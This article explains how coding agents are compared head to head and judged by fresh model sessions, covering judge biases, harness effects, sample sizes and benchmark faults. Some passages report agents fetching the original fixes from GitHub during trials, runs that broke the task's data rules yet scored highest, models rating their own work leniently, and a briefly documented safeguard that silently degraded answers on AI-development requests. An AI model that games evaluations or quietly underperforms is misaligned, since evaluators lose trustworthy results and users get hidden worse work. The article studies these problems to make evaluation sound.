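# Head-to-head coding comparisons judged by fresh model sessions: how they are run, how the judges err, and how far they agree with human reviewers

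## What the method is and why people use it

A head-to-head coding comparison tests which of two AI models does a programming job better. Both models receive the same codebase and prompt and work separately. New sessions of a model that took no part in the work then compare the two results and choose the better one, and the person running the comparison counts the choices. Engineering teams use the method because expert reviewers are slow and expensive, because it works on a team's own code, and because both results often pass automatic tests, which then don't show which is better.

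Maman's *Codex 5.3 vs. Opus 4.6* describes a small example from start to finish. OpenAI and Anthropic had released the two models at practically the same time, and Maman, a software developer, wanted to know which was better. The task came from monocrate, an open-source tool from Maman's team for publishing packages out of a monorepo (one repository that holds several packages). Maman gave four coding agents a few sections of its README, about 1,500 characters, as a specification and told them to implement it as a complete, publishable TypeScript repository. The agents were Codex 5.3, Opus 4.6 and their predecessors, Codex 5.2 and Opus 4.5. The fifth entry was the real monocrate code, which a human and Opus 4.5 had built iteratively.

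Seven language models judged the five entries in pairs. Each model saw all ten pairs twice, with the two repositories' positions swapped the second time, so each pair received 14 answers. The question was "which repo is a better starting point?", which Maman deliberately chose over "does it work?"

The existing codebase won 79% of its match-ups, Codex 5.3 won 63% (35 of 56), Opus 4.6 43%, Codex 5.2 41% and Opus 4.5 25%. Codex 5.3 beat Opus 4.6 by 10 to 4 and also beat both older models, while Opus 4.6 and Codex 5.2 tied 7–7. The totals imply that Codex 5.3 won only 4 of its 14 match-ups against the existing codebase. Maman declared Codex 5.3 the clear winner among the agents and called the set-up a reliable yardstick of their overall coding ability. The yardstick claim goes much too far, because all 140 answers concern the same five repositories, built from one short specification. They are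 very weak evidence about what the agents would do with a different job.

### The terms

A contestant is a model together with its harness and settings. The harness, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is the program that gives the model tools, prompts and a working loop. A bare model cannot open files or run a compiler, so a comparison of coding models is nearly always a comparison of harnesses as well. *Position* (2026), a critique of coding benchmarks, lists among their main faults that scores conflate the model with its harness. After reviewing 164 scholarly works and 100 practitioner records, Jarmak (2026) similarly concluded in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that people evaluate agents as models, although they deploy them as whole systems, and that many apparent model failures originate elsewhere in the system.

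A judge is a model asked which of two pieces of work is better. It works in a fresh session, which carries over no conversation, memory or files from the sessions that produced the work. This prevents the judge from recalling its own work, but it may still share preferences with the contestants, the models that wrote the code. Two of Maman's judges, GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came from the same developers as the contestants.

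A verdict is one judge session's answer on one pair: first, second or tie. An order swap means judging the same pair twice, with the order of the outputs reversed the second time, as Maman did. A rubric is a written list of criteria that a judge uses to mark each output. Maman's judges answered a single question, but many comparisons use a rubric, and the choice affects the outcome.

### Where model judging comes from

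The practice grew out of chatbot evaluation. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a substitute for human raters. They wrote the MT-Bench set of 80 two-turn questions, ten of them about coding. Six models answered the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which answers were better. With ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with a human rater 85% of the time, and two human raters agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%.

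*Judging the Judges* (2026) credits MT-Bench with popularising the use of language models as evaluators. MT-Bench's 85% agreement figure, or the "over 80%" in its abstract, describes one old model judging mostly short chat answers, which are very different from a TypeScript repository. People still cite it as if it applied to model judges in general. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) accepts it as support for using judges to screen outputs in some settings, but adds that it does not establish their reliability for all domains, rubrics or levels of risk.

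Zheng and colleagues also named the biases that still occupy the field:

- **Order.** They showed judges pairs of very similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in 24%.
- **Length.** They padded answers with reworded copies of the answers' own lists. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 rated the padded version better 91% of the time, GPT-4 9%.
- **Self-preference**, which they called self-enhancement. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than human raters did, and Claude-v1 gave its own 25% more. But both also favoured some other models, GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the data were too thin to settle whether the effect was real.

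To counter the order effect, in which a judge favors an answer because of its position, researchers asked each judge twice, with the answers swapped, and counted a win only when both verdicts favored the same answer. Swapping is still the most common remedy, according to *Judging the Judges*.

### Choosing between two outputs, or scoring each one

A judge can see both outputs and choose the better one, or see and mark one output at a time, with the higher mark winning. Zheng and colleagues point out that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of contestants. Five contestants make 10 pairs, and ten make 45. Marking outputs separately avoids this growth, but they add that it may miss small differences, and that marks are likely to shift more than choices do when the judge model changes.

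For code, the evidence favours having the judge choose between two outputs rather than score each one alone. *CriterAlign* (2026) measured how often each approach predicted which of two pieces of code a person had preferred. When the judge scored each output alone against a rubric, the best variant was right 55.0% of the time. When the judge compared the two outputs directly on each criterion, using rubrics built the same way, accuracy rose to 61.8%. A judge that gave one overall verdict without separate criteria reached 60.4%, so the rubric helped slightly, and only when the judge applied it to the pair. Even the full system, which added further filtering of criteria and guidance from human preferences, reached only 66.3%.

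Part of the explanation is that separate scores often tie. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) tested this on descriptions of a simulated lander, not on code. The stronger of its two judges gave so many scores of 0 or 9 that half of the relevant pairs tied. When the same judge ranked the descriptions instead, 2.7% tied. The MT-Bench data fit this explanation. With ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time whether it chose between answers or scored them separately. Scoring agreed with people less often than choosing (60% versus 66%) only when ties were included.

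Picking the better of two programs also has a weakness, because it does not show whether either one is good. *AgentLens* (2026), a system for reviewing the work of coding agents, addresses this by first having a model review and score each agent's run separately. The evaluators turn to side-by-side judging when the separate scores do not explain a practical difference. The side-by-side score measures only the gap between the two agents, so agents that fail in the same way get a tie.

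### Why tests do not settle the matter

Unlike a chat answer, code can be tested by running it. The result doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of the style, and where a good test exists, it is a better guide to whether a program works than any judge's opinion. If both programs pass, though, the test doesn't show which is better.

Gradle, which makes the build tool of the same name, ran such a case in September 2026 using a bug in its own documentation. Some links in its reference pages led to the Java 21 documentation instead of the Java 17 documentation. Gradle gave the bug to Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code and to GPT-6 Astra in Codex, with the same prompt, the same commit and the same limits of 50 turns, 5 million tokens and 45 minutes. The rubric required a fix in the right configuration, wired to the setting that other Gradle documentation already used, and code that compiled. An independent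 model marked each fix against the rubric and passed both.

The post's author would merge only Fable's fix, "no argument". Fable added 13 lines in the style of the surrounding file, a comment explaining why the setting was there, and a regression test to catch the bug if it came back. Astra's three-line fix was equally correct, but it had no test. It would also apply to every set of source files later added to that part of the build, with no comment to warn whoever added them. Astra was a little faster (12 minutes against 14) and cheaper ($3.54 against $4.34).

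The rubric did not cover tests, scope or comments, so its even result is unsurprising. A judge that saw the two fixes side by side might have noticed the same differences the author did, but Gradle did not try that. The harnesses may also explain some of the contrast. Claude Code includes a tool for fetching web pages, and Fable used it to read the source of the program that generated the faulty links. Codex routed everything through a single command tool, and Astra worked only from the checked-out repository.

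Results on SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard benchmark for coding agents, also show that code can pass its tests without being fit to merge. The benchmark's 500 problems are real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. An agent sees the report and the code, and succeeds if its change passes hidden tests, some of which failed before the fix and some of which check that nothing else broke. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation group METR asked four active maintainers of three of those projects to review 296 changes written by AI agents, without telling them who or what had written each one. About half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. That figure is adjusted for the maintainers' strictness, since they accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had actually merged. Their reasons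 for rejection included poor style, damage to other code, and failure to fix the reported problem.

The newest models in METR's study were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both now well behind the frontier, and each agent had one attempt with no chance to respond to comments, so the proportion may be quite different today. That a gap exists does not depend on the particular model, because the tests were never meant to measure style or ease of maintenance.

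Pass rates also miss differences in speed. *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike* (2026) examined 262 benchmark problems that each had at least two genuinely different correct fixes among those written by four frontier models and the original developer. In up to 42% of the problems, the fixes differed measurably in running time or in the number of instructions executed, and the ranking of models by speed was nearly the reverse of their ranking by problems solved. This is a reason not to rely on pass rates, but it gives little reason to use model judges, since a profiler measures speed better than a judge reading the code.

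The benchmarks have also become less reliable. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems that its o3 model could not solve consistently. Engineers found serious faults in the tests or problem descriptions of 59.4% of the 138. In one case, the tests import a function by a name that the problem description never mentions, so a correct solution fails if it uses another name. Every frontier model that OpenAI probed could also reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks, which means it had seen them in training.

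OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and frontier models went from solving 23.3% of its public tasks to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken too, and OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. Some of the broken tasks had tests that were too strict, while others had tests so weak that incomplete fixes passed.

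Even a sound public benchmark tests models on somebody else's code. Superconductor's *GPT-5.3 Codex vs Opus 4.6*, a vendor's blog post, gives this as the reason for a home-made comparison, because the firm writes Ruby on Rails with some unusual components and SWE-bench is all Python. The firm had an AI infer specifications from its own past changes, gave them to the agents, and had three models grade the results. But a home-made benchmark may not separate the models clearly. In Fullscript's *Benchmarking the agents that write our code*, three Claude models finished within 4.5 points of each other, close enough for their order to depend on the choice of statistic. The scores were close because all three models could do the routine work. A benchmark that resembles a team's real work will consist mostly of such tasks, and the remaining differences on them are the kind that Gradle's author cared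 about.

### What to ask of a result

Readers of such a result need to know whether repeating the comparison with the same judges would give the same result, and whether competent people would agree with it. These have to be checked separately. Zheng and colleagues raised GPT-4's consistency under order swaps from 65.0% to 77.5% by adding worked examples to the prompt, but warned that high consistency may not imply high accuracy.

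A score alone, such as Maman's 10–4, is little evidence of whether a result is repeatable. Seven judges gave two verdicts each, once with each repository first. Five may have chosen Codex 5.3 both times and two Opus 4.6 both times, in which case order made no difference and the majority is solid. But the score would also be 10–4 if three judges chose Codex 5.3 both times and the other four picked whichever repository came first. The 7–7 between Opus 4.6 and Codex 5.2 could come from seven judges who all picked by position. More judging also would not show whether the agents would write equally good code on a second attempt, because that requires running the agents again.

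Maman reports no human review of the five repositories. Gradle's trial had only one human reader, who had studied both transcripts and knew which model had written each fix.

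## Giving two models the same job

Judges see only the finished code. If one model had more time, a clearer prompt or access to the answer, they may notice that its code is better, but they cannot tell why. The person running the comparison has to rule out these advantages when choosing the tasks, files and settings.

### From the tasks to the saved logs

**Tasks.** The choice of tasks determines which work the result applies to. A team can take tasks from its own past changes, as Superconductor did. Both models then get the code from before a change and a description of what the team wanted. Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, built 179 tasks this way from four private codebases. A review meant to keep the solutions out of the prompts led to corrections in 51 of the tasks. The tasks should also cover the different parts of the work. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*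 (2026) replayed public benchmark results with fewer tasks. With three quarters of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite, the share of undecided comparisons fell below the 25% target when each repository was guaranteed at least one task, but not under a proportional rule.

Both models must start from the same commit (saved version of the code). When the task is to reproduce a past change, the original solution already exists, and agents may find it. In early runs on SWE-bench Verified for *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) gave agents web access, and in 71% of the trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agent fetched the original fix from GitHub. They discarded those runs and cut off the network. With private code, the solution may be in the Git history, so it is safest to export the starting commit into a new repository with no later commits and no link to the original.

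**Prompt.** A short prompt leaves the design to the model, so the comparison mostly measures design choices, while a long, exact prompt measures how faithfully the model follows instructions. Either is fine if it matches how the team works. Follow-up messages are harder to keep equal because an operator naturally coaxes an agent that stops halfway. It is better to send none, or to write one in advance and send it to both models.

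Standing instructions are also part of the prompt. A skill is a file of instructions that an agent can load when needed, and Claude Code and Codex look for skills in different folders. If a team keeps its conventions only in Claude Code's folder, Codex has a harder job because it doesn't see them, even if the task prompt is the same. *Skill Roulette* (2026), a study of how often agents use skills, therefore placed the same text in both folders.

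**Isolation.** Each run needs its own copy of the code in its own container or virtual machine, so that no agent can read another's work or inherit its settings. Separate folders on one computer are not enough. Lansweeper's *Codex vs Claude* had to discard its first comparison of two Codex login methods, whose outputs looked credible, because an environment variable on the host had switched the "subscription" runs to the other method. The environment must also match the grader's. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), 13 trials failed because two harnesses used a different version of Node from the grader's.

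Current models have an effort setting, which controls how much they reason before and between actions. Leaving both models at their defaults does not make the comparison equal, because the defaults can differ. *Skill Roulette* reports that on October 10, 2026, the default was medium for Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code and low for GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex. Choosing the same level for both doesn't guarantee the same amount of work either, since each company defines its own levels. A comparison can use the defaults to show what most users get, or the highest settings to show what the models can do, but it is a mistake to mix the two.

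Time and token limits favour the faster, terser model, which may be what the team wants. The team needs to decide in advance how to treat a run that hits the limit. Arjmandi stopped agents after 20 minutes and tested whatever code was there. Of the 81 runs stopped this way, 22 had already produced code that passed.

Differences in such settings can be larger than differences between models. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) found that Anthropic reported a score of 26.9% for Claude Opus 5 on AutomationBench, while Meta reported 50.3% for the same model. Comparing scores from two announcements therefore can't replace running both models under known conditions.

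**Records.** The judges receive the diffs. The logs, exact model, harness version and settings let someone check afterwards whether the comparison was fair. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, then traced how every delivered program used its data. Ten of 312 runs had broken the task's data rules, and those ten included the seven highest scores in the study. The researchers would have mistaken these runs for the best work if they had kept only the scores.

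### Each maker's harness, or one harness for both

Running each model in its maker's harness compares two products as people use them, while running both in a neutral harness comes closer to comparing the models themselves. How much the choice matters is disputed. Arjmandi's September 2026 study tested this by running the same model in different harnesses.

Claude Opus 4.8 worked in Anthropic's agent kit, and GPT-5.5 worked in OpenAI's Codex kit. Both also worked in deepagents, a harness that accepts models from several makers. Each model tried the same 80 tasks twice in each of its two harnesses, and hidden tests decided whether the code passed. Sixty-one tasks came from the private codebases, and 19 were programming contest problems published after the models' documented training cutoffs. The table gives each model's pass rate in its maker's harness minus its pass rate in deepagents, in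 percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Tasks | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All 80 | −1.25 (−10.0 to +7.5) | +1.25 (−4.4 to +6.9) |
| 61 repository tasks | −9.0 (−17.2 to −0.8) | +1.6 (−5.7 to +9.0) |
| 19 contest tasks | +23.7 (+2.6 to +44.7) | 0 (every run passed) |

On average, neither model did detectably better in its maker's harness. The harnesses may still differ, because the intervals allow a difference of several points either way. The 80 tasks are also not a random sample, since Arjmandi deliberately included all 24 tasks on which the two companies' products had disagreed in a trial run.

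With Opus, Anthropic's harness did worse on repository tasks and much better on contest tasks, and these effects offset each other in the average. Shuffling the task labels at random rarely produced a contrast as large (p = 0.003), but Arjmandi divided the tasks this way only after seeing the results, so the pattern needs a new experiment to confirm it. If it holds, a team that tests on short puzzles could pick the wrong harness for its repository.

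The overall result for Opus also depends on the time limit. With deepagents, 32 of 160 runs reached the limit, and 11 of those still passed. With Anthropic's harness, one run reached it. If runs that reached the limit counted as failures, deepagents would fall from 80 passes to 69, and Anthropic's harness would lead with 78.

Liu and Han's larger study found a similar pattern on average. They ran seven models through Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness with a single tool, and repeated many runs unchanged. On 45 hard tasks, a plain rerun changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, as did a change of harness, while a change of model altered 26%. The harness made a larger difference for some models. OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two with one Qwen model, apparently because it does not continue a response that reaches the length cap, but it scored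 14 points above mini-SWE-agent with a DeepSeek model. *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, which covers three models and three harnesses, attributes 2.7% of the variation in outcomes to the model and 0.3% to the harness.

However, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice between comparable frontier models. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169 by changing how one harness shortened old tool output and responded to stalled work. But Lewis had limited the model to a context window of about 20,000 tokens, where managing old output matters far more than it does for a model with ample room.

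The measurements suggest that the choice of harness has a small effect on average, with large exceptions that nobody can predict from the harness's name. When two models are close, one such exception is enough to reverse their order. All these studies scored code by running tests, so they don't show whether a harness changes a fix's comments, added tests or scope, which side-by-side judges often have to rely on.

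A team choosing a product should therefore use each maker's harness and report the winner as a product. Anyone making a claim about the models needs a neutral harness, and preferably two or more. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, give the reason in a formula for how well a benchmark ranks models:

reliability = M / (M + T/t + H/h + E/(t × h))

M is the variance between models that persists across tasks and harnesses. T and H are the variance that arises because different models suit different tasks and different harnesses, respectively, and E is the remaining noise. The numbers of tasks and harnesses are t and h. A reliability of 1 means that the ranking would stay the same with new tasks and new harnesses. Adding tasks shrinks T/t and E/(t × h) toward zero but doesn't change H/h. In 22 benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues estimated reliabilities of 0.94 to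 0.99 for ranking fixed pairs of model and harness, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking the models themselves. Unlimited tasks would have raised the reliabilities for models by at most about 0.10.

Putting one company's model in its rival's harness is the worst option. *kw-bench* (2026) describes the problems this caused. Claude Code returned PDF pages as images, which works only if the model can read them as Claude does, and the outside model could not call Codex's patch and search tools at all.

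### When a different model answers

Even with everything else fixed, a different model may answer in place of the one being tested. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added automatic classifiers to screen requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI development. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, in the newsletter The Batch, reported that the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged prompts in Claude Code. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event and not in the answer. Testers who sent flagged prompts through the programming interface (API) got a refusal unless they had turned on a fallback.

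Artificial Analysis, which publishes model rankings, recorded fallbacks from Fable to Opus on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks, Fable refused about 35%. In Claude Code, it passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, but the pass rate was only 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus. Counting every task as Fable's work would have given 22.0%. The average changes little, but in a comparison of one or two tasks, Opus might have produced the whole result.

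For a few days, Fable had a safeguard that, according to Anthropic's documentation, would "limit effectiveness" on requests about developing frontier language models without telling the user. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) recorded on June 11 that Anthropic had apologised after protests and promised a visible switch to Opus instead.

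Newer models still have this problem. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 all fall back, now to Opus 5 or Opus 4.8 depending on the subject. The classifiers also check files and search results that the model reads, so a harmless prompt can trigger a switch if, for example, the repository contains code that tests for security holes. Claude Code shows a notice and then stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation, and the switch is easy to miss in an unattended run. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a similar fallback, in which suspicious requests for GPT-5.3-Codex, the winner among the agents in Maman's comparison, go to the older GPT-5.2.

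Arjmandi checked the model's name before each phase, which catches a wrong configuration but not a switch to another model in the middle of a task. In Claude Code, a tester can turn off automatic switching, so that a flagged request pauses the run instead. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that each API response names the model that produced it and lists every attempt. The tester has to log this for every turn, because after a switch, later turns can go straight to the substitute for about an hour without the marker that announces a handover. Runs with a switch don't belong in a comparison of models, but they can stay in a comparison of products, since customers experience the same switches.

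### How many runs, and on how many tasks

An agent given the same job twice usually writes different code, and one version is sometimes much worse than the other. In August 2026, Lansweeper gave three pairs of OpenAI and Anthropic models a small repository in which the code for a notification sound was correct and its documentation was wrong. A ten-point rubric gave points for exact corrections and for leaving the working code alone. Each model ran five times at high effort, starting from identical files.

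OpenAI's models won 12 of the 15 matched trials, lost two and tied one. But the result of a single trial could be misleading. GPT-5.6 Terra averaged 9.8 points and Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 6.2, yet Sonnet won one of their five trials. GPT-5.6 Luna's scores ranged from 5 to 10, and it failed to beat Claude Haiku 4.5 in two of five trials. Even three runs can be too few to show how much scores vary. In an earlier Lansweeper sample, all three runs scored 10, but the five runs that replaced them ranged from 8 to 10.

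Setting the temperature to 0, which should make a model always choose its most likely next word, does not remove this variation. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each configuration ten times on SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst runs of the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the spread persisted at temperature 0. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and these small differences grew into different solutions.

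Separating similar contestants on a single task can take dozens of runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each on their flight-delay task. When they compared two agents on the same model by averages of three runs, the weaker agent came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. A common approximation for the number of runs each contestant needs is 16 × (s/d)², where s is the standard deviation between runs and d is the difference to detect. This came to about 66 runs each for the widest gap they saw between two agents on one model, and about 21 for the benefit of a larger model.

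More runs on one task reduce only the luck of the run. Lansweeper could have run its six models a thousand times and learned a great deal about one faulty specification, but nothing about how they would handle a database migration. The uncertainty in an average difference between two contestants has both parts:

variance = B/t + W/(t × r)

Here t is the number of tasks and r is the number of runs per task. B measures how much the true gap between the contestants varies from task to task, and W measures how much the gap varies between runs. If the total number of runs, t × r, is fixed, the second term is fixed too, while the first shrinks as t grows. So if the total number of runs is the only limit, it is best to use as many different tasks as possible and run each once.

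Liu and Han's figures allow a rough estimate of the gain. On their hard tasks, rerunning the same model changed 13% of outcomes and switching models changed 26%, which suggests that about half of the disagreement between two models in single runs is luck. B and W are then each about 0.13. With 40 runs per model, the standard error of the difference in pass rates is about 8 percentage points for 40 tasks run once each and about 13 for ten tasks run four times each.

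Repeats make more sense when tasks are expensive to prepare. If preparing a task costs as much as k runs of both models, the best number of runs per task is about √(k × W/B), or three when k is 9 and W equals B. Repeats help only where outcomes vary between runs. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small agent attempted 128 tasks eight times each and got the same result every time on 93 of them. In *AgentLens*, 16 of 32 test cases gave mixed results over five runs. Running a few tasks twice at the start shows whether outcomes vary.

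Few home-made comparisons are large enough to detect small differences. Liu and Han calculate that running 45 tasks once in each of two harnesses would detect a true gap of 13 points only about half the time. With 445 tasks, the comparison would detect a gap of about 5 points four times in five.

### What one large task can show

Every's *Senior Engineer Benchmark* (2026) consists of a single job that is too big to repeat dozens of times. Contestants rewrite the live-editing system in Proof, a document editor that kept crashing after its launch. They all start from a snapshot of the code dated March 17, 2026, in a new repository with no link to the original. Every also bars them from GitHub, web search and production logs so they cannot look up the later human repairs.

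Human senior engineers rewrote the same snapshot, and Every calibrated the rubric using their results, which scored 89 and 96 out of 100. Claude Fable 5 scored 91, Claude Opus 4.8 63, GPT-5.5 62.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 33.5. The human scores make the models' scores easier to interpret, since a 91 alone could be mediocre or close to perfect. They also show that two good engineers can score seven points apart with different designs.

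The models did not get quite the same job, as Every acknowledges. The opening prompt was identical, but the follow-ups differed. Every told Fable to run the verification suites and audit its design rules against the code and tests, and the rubric gives 25 points for evidence of correctness. GPT-5.5 carried out a plan written by Opus 4.7 instead of its own. Fable ran at maximum effort and the others one step lower. Each score comes from one selected run, and in the one case where Every reports two model graders' scores separately, for Opus 4.7, they gave the same work 29 and 38. The half-point difference between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 is therefore not meaningful. Fable's 28-point lead is too large to be explained by a nine-point grading difference, but some of it may come from the extra effort, the better-aimed follow-up or a lucky run.

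A single task can show that a result is possible. With some direction, Fable at least once produced a rewrite that scored between those of two senior engineers. A single task can also expose particular failures, such as old code paths left in place beside the new ones. It cannot show how a second attempt or another codebase would turn out, and Maman's comparison has the same limit.

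## Setting up the fresh judge sessions

A judge session should begin with only the task, the two results and the judge's instructions. Opening a new window does not guarantee this, because coding tools can carry notes from one session to the next. The person running the comparison also has to decide what the judge may look at, what question it answers, and how easily it can guess who wrote the code.

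### What a fresh session removes

A model that judges code in the session where it wrote the code still has the whole conversation in its context, including the reasoning behind each decision and its own statements that the work was finished. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) measured how this affects the model's ratings. GPT-5 wrote patches for SWE-bench problems and rated how likely each was to be correct, and the benchmark's tests showed which ones were. When the patches were presented in a new context as a user's submissions, GPT-5 rated a passing patch above a failing one 99% of the time. The figure fell to 92% when it rated the patch in a follow-up turn and to 89% when it did so in the same response as the patch, mostly because failing patches got higher ratings.

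Claude Sonnet 4 also rated GPT-5's patches, and stayed at 99% even when the conversation made them look like its own earlier work. Telling a model that it had written a patch also made little difference, usually less than half a point out of ten. The bias came from rating a patch in the same conversation where the model had produced it, and a new session avoids that.

It is less clear whether fresh sessions also find more faults. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. Fresh sessions scored 28.6% on F1, a measure that combines the share of errors found with the share of reports that were right. A second review in the original session scored 21.7%, but a single review there scored 27.1%, a difference from the fresh sessions too small to show which is better. The first version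 of the paper had reported that fresh sessions clearly beat the single review too, but Song withdrew that claim after finding that it rested on one lucky run and on another whose records could not be verified. The fresh reviews were also in English and the others in Korean, which may have affected even the remaining result.

Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic described reaching the same arrangement by trial and error in a March 2026 engineering post about agents that build whole applications. When Claude graded its own work, it praised it confidently even when the quality was obviously mediocre, so Rajasekaran gave the grading to a second agent. The second agent was still lenient, because it was also a language model and tended to be generous to model output. But making a separate evaluator sceptical was far easier than making the builder critical of its own work. In early runs, the evaluator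 found real faults, then decided they were minor and approved the work. Several times, Rajasekaran read its logs for judgments that seemed wrong and rewrote its prompt.

Leniency does less harm in a head-to-head comparison, because a judge that is equally lenient to both sides can still pick the better one. Tuning the judge prompt is riskier, because someone who keeps rewriting it until the verdicts look right may be tuning it towards the expected winner. It is best to tune the prompt on pairs outside the comparison and then leave it unchanged.

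The builder and the evaluator in that post were both Claude. A fresh session of the same model has the same weights, so it may still favor the code it would have written itself.

### When a session is not fresh

In Shopware's *An experiment in working with multiple AI models*, developer Martin Bens ran every review in its own session, separate from the conversation that had produced the code. The code backed up and restored the data of a small app. Codex reviewed it for eight rounds, until Bens's quota ran out, and Claude Sonnet agents took over. They found, among other things, that an import failing halfway could wipe the user's data. When the quota returned, Codex checked the code that Sonnet had reviewed and made 16 more findings, 14 of which led to fixes.

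The two model families seem to notice different bugs, though their access to memory may explain the difference. The Sonnet agents could read the project's memory files, which are notes the tool keeps about a codebase. Codex had a memory feature switched on, so it may have recognised code from earlier sessions. Bens could not tell whether Sonnet had caught the restore bug because it reads code differently or because it had better notes.

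Bens then ran a controlled version on the same code, reset to a point where it contained seven known defects. This time, Bens turned off Codex's memory, kept the commit with the fixes out of the visible Git history, kept two files describing the defects out of the repository, and prevented the reviewers from changing any files. Bens also specified the model and effort level for every run, because a model setting deleted from a configuration file had reappeared on its own.

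Instruction files in the repository can also influence the judge. Microsoft (2026) gives the example of a team's AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for coding agents, that "overrides half of its default behavior". A judge that opens the repository may load the same file, and if a contestant has edited it, that contestant has written part of the judge's instructions. It is safer to delete such files from the judge's copy and put any conventions that should count into the judge prompt.

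### What the judge may see and do

The judge can get just the two diffs or both complete repositories. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) provides some evidence for giving it just the diffs. Eight models reviewed 100 proposed changes to open-source projects, and Kumar scored their comments against those of the human reviewers. All eight did best with the diff, a short summary and minimal metadata. Adding excerpts of surrounding code lowered every model's score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped from 0.190 to 0.135, although the prompt grew by only about 200 tokens. Strangely, its score fell most on problems that a reviewer needs the surrounding code to understand, from 0.22 to 0.10.

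In that experiment, though, a program chose the excerpts in advance. According to *AACR-Bench* (2026), another test of code review, a model given the wrong snippets by automatic retrieval catches only the problems it could have seen in the diff anyway. An agent that looks things up when it needs them has an advantage. Some faults also don't show in a diff, such as a new function that duplicates an existing one. It makes sense to start the judge on the diffs and let it open any other file. Where the contestants built something from scratch, as in Maman's comparison, the judge has to read the repositories.

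A judge that only reads code is cheap to run and cannot damage anything, but it is easily fooled about whether the code works. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, had three models mark patches from successive versions of coding agents without running them, and checked the marks against test results. In eight of the 60 comparisons (20 pairs of versions, each marked by three judges), the judge's marks showed a clear improvement that the tests could not establish. The judges also accepted more failing patches as the agents grew more capable, perhaps because a stronger agent's mistakes look more plausible. Li's judges marked one patch at a time. A judge that sees both patches might do better, but there is little reason to count on it.

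Anthropic's evaluator had a browser tool and clicked through each application as a user would. Rajasekaran shows why this is useful with the example of a game editor built without an evaluator. It looked finished, but when the game started, the characters did not respond to any input. However, the evaluator tended to test superficially. In a comparison, a judge that decides what to run may also test one result more thoroughly than the other. It is fairer to run the same build, tests and scripted clicks on both results beforehand and give every judge the same output.

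File permissions should then keep the judge from changing anything. Instructions are a poor substitute. In Shopware's experiment, one review hung for half an hour because its instructions banned shell commands, which Codex also uses to read files.

### What to ask

A judge can answer one overall question or work through a rubric, which sets out in advance what counts and makes vague questions easier to answer. Rajasekaran found that Claude could not consistently say whether a design was beautiful, but could say whether it followed stated principles. A rubric may improve accuracy only slightly, as in *CriterAlign*.

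Splitting a judgment into too many small parts can make it much less accurate. *When Is a Multi-Agent Code Judge Actually Grounded?* (Aly, Assaf and Kobti, 2026) tested MARCH, a system that breaks an opinion about a piece of code into small claims and has a separate agent check each one. Small Qwen3 models told a correct solution from a subtly faulty one 73.4% of the time when asked directly, but only 20.7% when they worked through MARCH, which called most pairs equal. In about three quarters of the comparisons, MARCH had asked the same questions about both solutions, and the checker agreed with four out of five claims, so there was often no basis for choosing between them. A rubric has the same defect if both results will satisfy its items, as happened with Gradle's rubric, which passed both fixes.

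Judges also skip parts of a rubric. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a model disagreed with the consensus of human raters on 25 of 115 patches, and in ten of those it had missed or misapplied a requirement. Another nine disagreements were about whether to accept changes that went beyond the problem. The human raters had also disagreed with each other about this, so a judge prompt needs a rule for extra changes. The best compromise is probably to ask one overall question, then list a few considerations in order of importance.

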